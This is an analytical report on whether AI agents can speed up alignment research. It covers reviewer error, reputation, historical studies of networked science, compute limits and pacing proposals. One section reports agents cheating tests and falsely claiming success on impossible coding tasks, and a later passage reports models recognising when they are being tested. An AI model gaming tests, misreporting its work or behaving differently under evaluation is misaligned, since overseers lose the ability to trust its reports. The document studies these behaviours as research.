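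Bowkis and colleagues argue that the flaws that remain after training may well be the ones people tend to miss. They give reasons and examples but don't compare the error rates of AI and human papers. Their point about unfamiliar mistakes also partly supports the case for audits. If people and AI systems make different mistakes, a human and an AI reviewer should together catch more than two humans or two AI systems would. But neither reviewer is likely to catch a false assumption that all ten papers rely on by auditing them one at a time, since each paper may be sound if the assumption is true.

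Competition between research groups could help with that. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* objected that the paper's model of research was too simple and asked how it would account for outside points of view and several powerful actors. Rival laboratories with different theories have a reason to attack each other's assumptions. Their criticism would be less useful if they all relied on similar AI models.

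### How often do agents misreport their work?

The objections so far concern honest mistakes, but AI agents also sometimes cheat or report success when they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the companies' own evaluations. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples.

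These rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, because the tests are designed to make cheating tempting. Their tasks are impossible, so the only honest course is to admit failure. Both companies have also released newer models since these tests. The monitor caught far less cheating in Anthropic's ten-failures experiment, where agents could make real progress.

The impossible tasks may still be relevant to alignment, because researchers often don't know in advance whether a problem has a solution. An agent given two days to find out why a model behaves strangely may not be able to do it. Bowkis and colleagues say that agents appear to become less honest as tasks get harder. If so, agents' reports will be least reliable on the questions where people most need help.

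Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of current models' errors are fairly easy to catch. A supervisor can run a program and see that it doesn't work. A false report about what an experiment means is harder to catch, because there may be nothing to run that would show it's false.

### Why AI agents lack a useful track record

Scientists save effort by relying on colleagues whose earlier work turned out to be sound, rather than checking everything they do. Birnholtz and Bietz heard of HIV researchers who lost status after others discovered that a published study had used low-quality data. Newer laboratories, especially in Africa, were proud when an external board rated their data excellent, because the rating showed they had reached a certain level of maturity.

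An AI model has little time to earn this kind of reputation because companies replace their models within months, and one model's good record may not apply to its successor. The threat of losing status also doesn't obviously restrain a model, although it may restrain the company that sells it.

AI does have the advantage that a laboratory can test a model more thoroughly than it could test a new colleague. Copies of a model share its tendencies, so a laboratory can test some copies on thousands of problems and learn a good deal about the rest. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on completed research projects whose results they have not seen, or on tasks that experts can judge but beginners can't. Either test would show how often a model reaches the right conclusion on problems that require judgement.

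A model's record on problems with known answers is useful only if the model behaves similarly on problems without them. Bowkis and colleagues think that researchers don't yet understand well enough how training on one task carries over to another. The main alternative is to break a difficult judgement into parts that people can check. In one version, two AI systems debate a claim and a person judges a single point that the argument depends on. But some of those points may still be hard to judge, and existing methods don't combine pieces of evidence well when their errors are correlated.

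Until researchers solve these problems, they can't rely much on an agent's reputation or on other agents' agreement with it. Automatic tests can do much of the checking on scored problems, but for other work somebody has to examine the experiments, the assumptions they share and the conclusions people draw from them. Adding agents produces more of this material without adding people who can judge it, so checking comes to limit the speed of the whole project, however fast the other steps become.

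## Who gained from networked science, and who gains from AI assistance?

The people who could check alignment research done by AI work at the companies that build the models, at universities, at small nonprofits or alone, and AI assistance may not help them all equally. From the late 1980s, social scientists asked whether computer networks helped some scientists more than others. Many people hoped at the time that e-mail would bring scientists at minor institutions into research that a small elite had dominated.

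### Three ways a new tool could change the gap

The peripherality hypothesis concerns scientists far from the centre of their field because of geography, age or the standing of their university. As Finholt describes it, electronic communication could help everyone equally, help the already advantaged most, or help the disadvantaged most.

Suppose that without a network, a scientist at a leading institution publishes three papers a year and one at a minor institution publishes one. If the network adds one paper for each, both are better off but the gap is still two papers. If it adds two for the peripheral scientist and one for the other, the gap shrinks to one. To tell these cases apart, researchers fit an equation such as:

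papers = a + b × use + c × peripheral + d × (use × peripheral)

Here "peripheral" is 1 for peripheral scientists and 0 for central ones. The benefit of using the network is b for central scientists and b + d for peripheral scientists. If d is zero, both groups gain equally. If d is positive, peripheral scientists gain more, and if it is negative, central scientists gain more, adding to their existing advantage.

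### What oceanographers gained

SCIENCEnet was a commercial network with about 4,000 subscribers, mainly in ocean science. It offered e-mail, project mailing lists, research-ship schedules and indexes to databases. For *Returns to Science*, Hesse, Sproull and colleagues sent a survey to 338 users in 1988 and received 257 replies. Scientists who used the network more had published more papers, won more professional recognition and knew more oceanographers.

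The link between use and publications was stronger for scientists at inland institutions, who were farther from the ships and the leading centres. This is the best-known evidence for levelling, but it is weak. If location made no difference, chance would produce a result this strong about 7 percent of the time, and this was one of nine such comparisons. "Inland" also meant more than five miles from the coast, so it included people who were a short drive from the harbour.

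Hesse and colleagues counted younger scientists as peripheral when looking at recognition, where the young seemed to gain more from the network. They counted older scientists as peripheral when looking at the use of remote sensing, where the old seemed to gain more, because older scientists had trained before the technique existed. Both readings are reasonable, but together they make the hypothesis hard to refute. The survey also can't show that the network caused these gains, since productive scientists have more reason to send messages. Most subscribers were active researchers, so even the peripheral ones were not very peripheral. Someone further from research, such as a college teacher of ocean science, might have had little use for ship schedules.

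A later survey by Walsh and Maloney covered 399 scientists in experimental biology, mathematics, physics and sociology. According to Finholt, those who used e-mail more were more productive, but there was only slight evidence that peripheral scientists benefited more than others. E-mail seemed to help nearly everyone without helping peripheral scientists catch up.

### Which universities gained from BITNET

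*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) had better evidence about cause, because Agrawal and Goldfarb knew when each university joined BITNET, an early network for e-mail and file transfer. They examined papers that researchers at 270 American universities published in seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. For each pair of universities, they compared how often researchers wrote papers together before and after both joined, using pairs that had not both joined as a control.

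Two universities were about 40 percent more likely to collaborate once both had joined the network. Collaboration did not rise significantly in the years before they joined, and it did not change when only one of them had joined, so it is fairly likely that the network caused the increase.

Agrawal and Goldfarb then split the universities into three equal groups by their federal research funding. The chance of a joint paper between a top and a middle university rose by 133 percent, much more than average. Middle universities also published more papers overall in these journals, while the top and bottom groups did not. The gains were greatest when the two universities were near each other, like the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area. In a small sample of the collaborations, many coauthors had previously been at the same institution, often as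 professor and student. E-mail seems to have worked best for people who already had common ground or could meet to build it.

Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let universities divide the labour. Researchers at a top university could win the grant and run the expensive equipment, then send the data to a middle-tier university for analysis. But Agrawal and Goldfarb did not observe who did what, and they can't say whether the network increased research as a whole, because the journals published a fairly steady number of papers.

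Other studies of BITNET found gains for different groups. *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2009) followed 3,771 life scientists over 25 years. Women, early- and mid-career scientists, and scientists at middle- and lower-ranked institutions produced more papers when their institutions got access. But the quality of research improved for scientists at top institutions, so the quality gap may have grown while the quantity gap shrank.

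*ICT, Collaboration, and Science-Based Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2020) found that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, in fields where knowledge is easy to codify. A later version, *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found no effect on corporate inventors without such connections. So the network helped people somewhat outside the centre, but only if they had university connections.

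### How easier contact can narrow collaboration

A scientist who can work with anybody may choose to work only with similar people. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997) argue in *Electronic Communities* that this can happen because people have time for only a limited number of colleagues. A chemist without a network talks to whoever is nearby, including the physicist down the corridor. With a network, the chemist can spend those hours talking to chemists on other continents, and may stop talking to the physicist.

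They measured this with an index that is 0 if everyone belongs to every community and 1 if no two communities share a member. In one example, twelve people of three types can each keep up with only a few others. When they are limited to their neighbours, the index is 0.35. When they can reach anyone and prefer their own type, it rises to 1 because the communities separate completely.

This result depends on the preferences Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson assumed. If people want more variety than their neighbours offer, easier contact brings communities together instead. The same reasoning applies to status. If leading scientists prefer to work with each other, they may have no time left for anyone else, and a beginner gains little from being able to e-mail them.

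BITNET did not separate the top universities from the middle ones, perhaps because of the division of labour. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson accept that people will work across groups if they benefit, and researchers at middle universities could offer useful work.

### What AI makes cheap, and what stays scarce

AI assistance lets an outside alignment researcher do much of what used to require a team. An agent can write the code for an experiment, search the literature and run standard tests on models that anyone can download. This should help most where engineers are scarcest, such as in a philosophy department that has an idea for testing honesty but no one to build the test. A university group with a modest grant could repeat Anthropic's April experiment on weak supervision, which needed only small open models and about $18,000 of agents' work.

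But heavy use of AI agents is expensive. In August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using roughly $600 worth a day. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $150,000 per person, which few academic grants could cover. An outsider with the same agent but a twentieth of the budget may gain less from it.

Computing power for large experiments, unreleased models and training data stay scarce however cheap agents become. Someone outside Anthropic could pay to use the agent that made training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but could not get that early version, so they could not test a method at the stage where the company would use it. A researcher who wants to find out whether a model learned to flatter people from particular documents needs to see those documents, and companies rarely release them.

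AI may make senior researchers' attention scarcer. If newcomers can each send out ten polished proposals instead of one, experienced researchers will have to ignore more of them. They might choose to work with people they already know, which would favour those at the centre. Distance already made senior scientists less likely to develop ideas with junior colleagues.

The history of BITNET suggests a further problem for outsiders. If middle-tier universities gained by analysing data for better-equipped partners, they gained from work that agents can now do. A researcher at an AI company who once needed a collaborator to write code may no longer look for one. Outsiders would then need to offer something that agents lack, such as a neglected question, knowledge from another field or independence from the company.

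One could test who benefits by tracking researchers' output as better agents become available. If AI reduces insiders' advantage, researchers outside AI companies should catch up, especially in work on open models. If the gap closes there but widens in work that requires a company's own models, lack of access is probably holding outsiders back more than lack of skill or labour.

### How much access do outsiders get?

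Finholt thought a fair test of the peripherality hypothesis would have to give outsiders instruments and data as well as e-mail. For alignment researchers, the closest equivalent to such an instrument is a model inside a company. Companies have let a few outside evaluators test models before release since at least 2023, and some went further in 2026.

In a pilot that began in February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) notes that this access included the models' raw written reasoning, which outsiders often cannot see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists unpublished material that METR had also seen: a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public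 version of a risk report.

Evaluators gained closer access in the autumn. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* announced that Anthropic had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they inspect. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

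These arrangements let outsiders check claims that the public would otherwise have to take on trust. But redactions can still leave readers with little information, as they did in METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The comparison with banking also overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there by agreement.

The announcements change little for most alignment researchers. They bring a few organisations closer to the centre, including METR, which is on both companies' lists. An evaluator's agreed scope may not include trying a new training method, and a doctoral student with a good idea still has no obvious way to apply. Even a wider scheme might produce many spectators, as the space physicists' collaboratory did, unless it also gave outsiders time on the models and somebody to explain the models to them.

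### Does AI narrow the choice of topics?

AI could help individual scientists and still make science narrower. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and checked a sample of the results against experts' judgements. The model identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 percent of the total.

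Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, received 4.84 times more citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the cause. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may have taken up AI first.

To measure the range of topics, they used another model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then took batches of papers and calculated:

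knowledge extent = distance from the batch's average position to its most distant paper

The typical extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers than for others, and the gap appeared in all six fields and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to engage with each other's work, so many people seemed to be following one popular result without building on each other's work. AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful, and had almost no relation to a topic's funding or earlier impact.

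The 4.63 percent is a difference between two sets of papers and doesn't mean that science as a whole shrank by that much. Some of the difference may arise simply because papers that share a method use similar words in their abstracts. Papers that all used microscopes, for example, might also look closer together than papers in general. Most of the evidence is also about older techniques for finding patterns in data, and a coding agent that can build a new experiment may affect people's choices differently.

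The pull towards data is more plausible, and there is a precedent for technology narrowing what scientists read. James Evans, a co-author, had earlier studied 34 million articles and found that as journals went online, new papers cited a relatively smaller and more recent set of articles, according to The Society Pages.

AI can also draw scientists toward neglected subjects. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structures of proteins. Basic research on proteins with no known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one, but early drug development did not rise with it. AlphaFold made neglected proteins easier to study by supplying missing information, whereas a tool that only works on existing data gives scientists a reason to stay in areas that already have data.

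### How benchmarks could steer alignment research

In alignment research, benchmarks could attract researchers just as plentiful data does. A researcher might be choosing between studying flattery, which has several public tests, and studying whether an assistant gradually changes a user's aims over a year of conversations. Agents can try dozens of training methods against flattery in two days and graph the improvement. Before anyone can study the gradual change, somebody must decide what would count as harmful and how to observe it. The flattery project leads to a paper sooner, and the paper gives others a result to beat. If many researchers choose flattery for these reasons, the field could make rapid progress on it while hardly anyone studies the slower failure.

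Agents may also narrow the choice of methods, as they did at times in both of Anthropic's experiments. Some concentration would be useful, because several groups working on one failure can repeat each other's experiments, and people may have built benchmarks for the most important failures first. AI could also widen the field by making new benchmarks easier to build, much as AlphaFold made neglected proteins easier to study, but so far agents have needed human direction to build good benchmarks.

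To find out which effect is stronger, someone could record whether each failure studied in alignment papers had a public benchmark when the project began. If AI is narrowing the field, researchers who start using agents heavily should move towards failures that already had benchmarks, and more so than colleagues who use agents less. If the heavy users instead studied more failures that nobody had measured, or built more of the first tests for them, the worry would be mistaken. Counting topics would not be enough, because a fast-growing field can add new topics while a rising share of its work goes to a few old ones.

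That comparison may soon be impossible because so few researchers now work without AI. Benchmark release dates offer another test. A new benchmark usually attracts papers, partly because people build benchmarks for problems that already interest them. If agents strengthen this effect, a benchmark released in 2026 should draw a larger share of the field's new work in its first year than a similar one released in 2022 did, while related failures without a benchmark should lose share.

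## How much can the whole speed up if some steps do not?

An agent that writes code ten times as fast as a person does not finish a research project ten times as fast. At the Great Lakes AIDS centre, scientists cut the time it took to write clinical protocols from weeks to hours, but they still had to recruit and follow patients. Computer designers ran into the same problem decades ago and have a simple formula for it.

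### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as that part's share of the total time allows. Engineers usually write his argument as:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the steps that get faster, and s is how many times faster they get. The other steps still take 1 − p of the original time, and the faster steps now take p ÷ s of it.

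Suppose an alignment project used to take 100 days (all numbers here are illustrative). Coding, running experiments and drawing graphs took 60 days, while choosing the question, arguing about the results and waiting for comments took 40. If agents do the 60 days' work ten times as fast, it takes 6 days. The other steps still take 40, so the project takes 46 days and is about 2.2 times as fast as before.

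But somebody also has to check what the agents did. If checking adds 15 days, or 15 percent of the original time, the project lasts 61 days and the speed-up falls to about 1.6. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the team would still need 40 days for its own work and 15 for checking, so the speed-up would be only 1.8. Halving the checking time instead would help slightly more.

Real figures from Anthropic show a similar gap. METR's *Notes* (2026), a collection of its rougher findings, includes Anthropic's report that contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues there that this plausibly makes individual researchers a little more than twice as productive. By Amdahl's law, an eightfold speed-up in coding would double overall speed if coding had taken 57 percent of the time. The comparison is loose, because merged code measures output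 rather than time, and more code is not always better. METR found in another note that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the team does the same project as before. In 1988 John Gustafson objected that people with more computing power usually take on bigger problems. Suppose the invented team keeps its 100-day schedule and runs agents for the 60 days it used to spend on experiments. In that time the agents can do experiments that would have taken 600 days by hand. With the other 40 days of work, that makes 640 days' work in 100 days, so by this measure the team does 6.4 times as much as before. The extra experiments are valuable if the question needs breadth, such as whether a method works on ten models instead of one, but much less so if they are minor variations.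 They would also need more checking.

### What happens when reviewers can't keep up

Checking can delay a project by much more than the hours a reviewer spends on it, because finished work has to wait its turn. In the simplest model of a queue, work arrives at random, one reviewer handles it in order, and some reviews happen to take longer than others. The average time from submission to finished review is then:

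average time = 1 ÷ (m − a)

Here m is the number of reviews the reviewer can complete per week, and a is the number of papers that arrive per week. In the table, m is set to ten for illustration.

| Papers arriving per week | Average time in the queue, including review |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks |
| 9 | 1 week |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks |

A reviewer with plenty of spare time soon catches up after a busy week, but one who is almost fully occupied may need months, and more papers arrive in the meantime. If ten or more papers arrive every week, the average wait keeps growing.

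Suppose agents increase a team's output from 5 papers a week to 9.9. Output almost doubles, but each paper takes fifty times as long to get through review. If the next experiment depends on the reviewer's verdict, the project may move more slowly than it did without the agents.

If the reviewer could manage 11 papers a week instead of 10, the ten-week wait would fall to about six days. The team could also have agents filter out weak papers first, although AI reviewers may share the authors' mistakes and pass the papers that most need a human reader. Clearing the backlog by reviewing each paper less carefully would be more dangerous, because shallow reviews are harder to notice than a ten-week queue and look much like thorough ones until somebody finds a mistake.

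### Substitutes and complements

A slow step doesn't have to stay slow if people can find another way to do the same work. Researchers who are short of chips can choose their experiments more carefully, and Claude Opus 5.5 did this well enough to need less than half the chip time that human experts needed. Economists call two inputs substitutes when more of one can easily make up for less of the other, and complements when each is of little use without the other, like a car and fuel.

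The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If research labour and computing power have an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, then:

output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ labour + 0.5 ÷ computing power)

If labour and computing power are both set to 1, output is also 1. Ten times as much labour with the same computing power raises output only to 1.8. Even unlimited labour raises it to at most 2, because researchers soon have many more ideas than they can test. The formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a job in which the steps that speed up originally took half the time.

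With an elasticity of 1, there would be no such ceiling. Ten times as much labour would multiply output by about 3.2, and a hundred times as much would multiply it by 10. The elasticity therefore matters a great deal once AI can supply very large amounts of labour, but nobody knows its value.

### Does computing power limit automated AI research?

In 2025 Ege Erdil argued that better algorithms come mostly from having more computing power, so algorithmic progress should slow once companies can no longer buy much more of it. *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, a 2025 LessWrong post, says he is probably partly right.

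The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives his view some support. At about 10¹⁵ training operations, the design it replaced would have needed about 6 times as much computing power to perform equally well, and at 10¹⁷ operations it would have needed 28 times as much. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports these results and extrapolates to about 91 times at the scale of the transformer's introduction in 2017. If other good ideas behave the same way, a million automated researchers restricted to small experiments would undervalue many of them.

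Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small. He imagines a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ operations one year and a better model with three times as many operations the next. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient. At the previous year's scale, they might have been only 2.5 times as efficient. The growth in computing power therefore exaggerates the gain, but only slightly, because the two measurements are just a year apart. Davidson made up these numbers, and he is guessing that companies measure efficiency this way. He asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

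The most direct evidence is the finding, in METR's assessment of Anthropic, that the company's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain this. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the finding as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra research labour hardly helps unless computing power also grows faster. The finding doesn't test the more moderate view, which he considers more plausible, that computing power caps the speed-up at several times today's pace.

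The formula above shows why. If computing power has a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, unlimited labour can multiply output by at most five. Doubling output would take only about 2.7 times as much labour, so a company's research speed could double while still far below the ceiling. METR saw no significant bottleneck over the next twelve months but was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

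There is also some doubt about how much of the doubling is due to AI. A company uses chips to train its main models and to run the experiments that come before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth only in the compute used to train the main models. He quotes an Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". If agents make experiments easy to write, a sensible company will find more chips to run them on.

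To estimate the effect, Tadepalli borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Suppose AI triples the effective amount of research labour and the company also triples its computing power for experiments. The extra labour alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast, and adding the computing power would make it 3 times as fast. On this model, AI accounts for 55 percent of the acceleration and computing power for 45 percent. METR had tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, and Tadepalli's split reduces that to 44 percent.

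He infers that Anthropic expanded its experiments in proportion, since that would have been in its interest. That inference is weak because chips are scarce and the company also needs them for customers. By his calculation, the figure for AI would return to 80 percent if each doubling of computing power made further chips about 2.5 times as expensive. But he is right that the two kinds of computing power need separate figures.

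In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist explains Anthropic's faster progress without relying on AI assistance or extra chips. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, so they may simply have benefited from the same technique later. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the late 2025 speedup, though Anthropic redacted the details.

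In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published evidence for both sides in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were among the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress requires ever larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a company may need thousands of experiments to discover how to train a model with less computing power.

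So limited computing power has not prevented a substantial acceleration, but it could still prevent a much larger one. Alignment research may reach that limit later, since researchers can do much of the work on small models, as Anthropic mostly did in its two experiments. Researchers who need to repeat such experiments on the largest models would run short of chips sooner.

### Can alignment research speed up and still fall behind?

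If alignment research is meant to make powerful AI safe before companies deploy it, its speed matters mainly relative to that of capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Suppose that, without help from AI, alignment researchers need six years to solve a problem and companies need eight years to build the system that makes it dangerous, so the solution arrives two years early. Now suppose AI makes alignment research twice as fast and capabilities research four times as fast. The solution then takes three years and the dangerous system takes two, so the solution arrives a year late. These numbers are also invented, and real alignment research has no single endpoint.

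METR's analysis of pretraining loss gives some idea of how quickly capabilities research may be moving. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss measurements for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. The measurements all use the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

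*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the models improved a great deal. The sevenfold speedup is therefore relative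 to a slow earlier rate. Two broader capability indexes show no matching speedup in 2026, as METR acknowledged in a December note described in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

The acceleration may also be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with spare chips to run it on. If so, AI assistance may not have contributed much, and loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. A few more models should be enough to tell whether it does.

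Even the more modest doubling at Anthropic would be hard for alignment research to match. The company's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when capabilities progress becomes twice as fast as before and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in November that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

Alignment research lacks an equally simple measure of progress, so nobody can plot the two speeds on one graph. Researchers could track how well new models do on tests of honesty and similar behaviour, but these tests may be becoming less informative. Girit, Hariharan and Shor, in METR's *Notes*, compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because a situation looks fake. A rising score might therefore mean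 that models behave better, or only that they are better at noticing tests.

Capabilities research may gain more from AI than alignment research, because it has more scores, including loss itself, that quickly show agents whether an idea worked. But alignment researchers run small experiments, so they depend less on chips. Their field also has only a few hundred experienced people, so it could grow very quickly if agents could do even half of what those people do.

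Companies can also change the speed of safety research relative to capabilities research by moving resources. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they use their chips, let an auditor verify it, and shift chips away from capabilities research. In their example, a company reduces the share of its computing power spent on capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent and increases the share spent on other research, including safety, from 4 to 11 percent. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

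The proposal depends on the debate about computing power, because if AI labour can easily replace chips, taking chips away will slow capabilities research much less than Larsen and Dean hope. It also requires someone to decide what counts as capabilities research, which is difficult because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, can make a model both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let a company relabel its capabilities work as safety.

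Pachocki proposes instead that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and pass each one only once they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. This would make capabilities research wait for the slower work. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit, because loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight models with the same loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as they did among the best open-weight models overall. If this holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss alone would at most halve the speed of progress.

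### Which slow steps are shrinking?

Agents have already removed much of the delay in writing code. The steps in the table are harder to shorten. The assessments are judgements based on the evidence so far rather than measurements.

| Slow step | What sets its pace | Is it shrinking? |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | The number of chips and the efficiency of training | Yes for a model of given ability, but companies can spend the savings on a better model |
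| Review | The time of people who can judge the work | Yes where a computer can check the result, much less where it takes judgement |
| Agreement on what counts as success | Discussion among researchers | Little sign of it |
| Evidence from deployment | How long people have used the system | Yes for rare but sudden failures, no for gradual ones |

By outside estimates, the largest training runs take three to four months. If better methods made training three times as efficient, a company could finish a three-month run in one month or train a much stronger model in the same three months. Competition favours the stronger model, and alignment researchers who need the finished model for their tests would then wait as long as before.

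Agreeing on what counts as success may be the hardest step to speed up. Faster agents do not directly settle disagreements like those among the researchers who judged safety proposals. They could help indirectly by running an experiment, but both sides would first have to agree on the experiment and accept that its result would be decisive.

Evidence from deployment comes faster when a system has more users, but only for some failures. If an assistant gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations and has ten million conversations a day, about ten cases will occur on the first day. But if it gradually changes what people want over a year of use, the full effect will take at least a year to observe, however many users it has. A company that replaces its model every few months will have released several successors by then.

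## Where does the comparison with collaboratories fail?

The predictions about AI depend on two assumptions: that researchers correctly worked out why collaboratories succeeded or failed, and that the same causes affect AI agents. There are reasons to doubt both.

### How good is the historical evidence?

Much of the evidence comes from case studies, in which researchers interviewed scientists and watched them work. Researchers can learn this way that a biologist could not install a program, but they can't easily learn how much better her research would have gone if she had. A funder could have measured that by giving collaboratories to a random twenty of forty similar projects and comparing the two groups. Instead, researchers relied largely on what scientists said about their own work, such as the AIDS researchers' recollection of writing protocols in hours rather than weeks.

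Some of the groups were tiny. Jirotka and colleagues cite heart modellers and scholars of ancient texts, whose skills few people in the world share. They see an advantage in evaluating new tools during scholars' daily work rather than in artificial experiments. This is more realistic but provides no comparison with the same work done without the tool.

Many researchers also helped to build what they studied. Hofer and colleagues list designing new technologies and social practices as one part of their approach, and evaluation as another. Builders have a reason to exaggerate success, so their reports of low use are fairly credible. A different bias is harder to rule out. People who study coordination and trust will tend to notice problems with them, and may overlook more ordinary causes. Jirotka and colleagues describe early video links between offices that did not seem to outlast the research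 projects that created them. Such a system may disappear because the grant ended, even if its users had plenty of common ground.

The wider field has similar weaknesses. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) found that research specifically on science teams is limited, and that much of the advice comes from studies of teams in general. Evaluations tend to count publications and less often examine how a team works or what happens to its members. In *Virtual Team Science*, Olson asks whether lessons from business teams apply to scientists working in different places, and reports that workshop participants felt many of them do. There is even less evidence that those lessons apply to AI agents.

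The theory's developers admit that they don't know which conditions for success matter most, perhaps because there are so many and some tend to occur together. The LTER summary lists eighteen. If each is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible combinations, and the project collected a little over 700 cases. Researchers wouldn't need to see every combination, but they would need the conditions to vary separately. Groups that have worked together before probably also share a vocabulary and trust each other, so researchers can't tell from their success which of these helped.

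Some predictions have better support. The evidence about tasks includes thousands of scientists' contributions to both local and remote projects, and the evidence about who gained from networks includes the dates when universities joined BITNET. But researchers still dispute whether distance makes published work less original.

### What agents can do that distant colleagues could not

Common ground should be less of a problem among agents than the history predicts, at least until their work diverges, because a program can copy an agent along with everything in its working memory. A thousand copies can start with the same background, while newcomers to the telecommunications company's scattered software team needed about two years to acquire theirs. Copying doesn't help an agent know what a human researcher has left unsaid.

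Olson and Olson connect distance with differences in time zone, culture and language. Time zones don't affect agents, and differences in culture and language shouldn't either. Agents can work all night, so predictions based on collaboratories probably underestimate how quickly they can carry out a well-defined job, although people will still read the results during working hours.

Complete records are a more limited advantage, because companies decide who sees them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines a large release of mathematical results from OpenAI, in which only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used and a summary of the model's attempts. Someone inside the company could presumably learn from the failed attempts at the other proofs, but an outsider could not.

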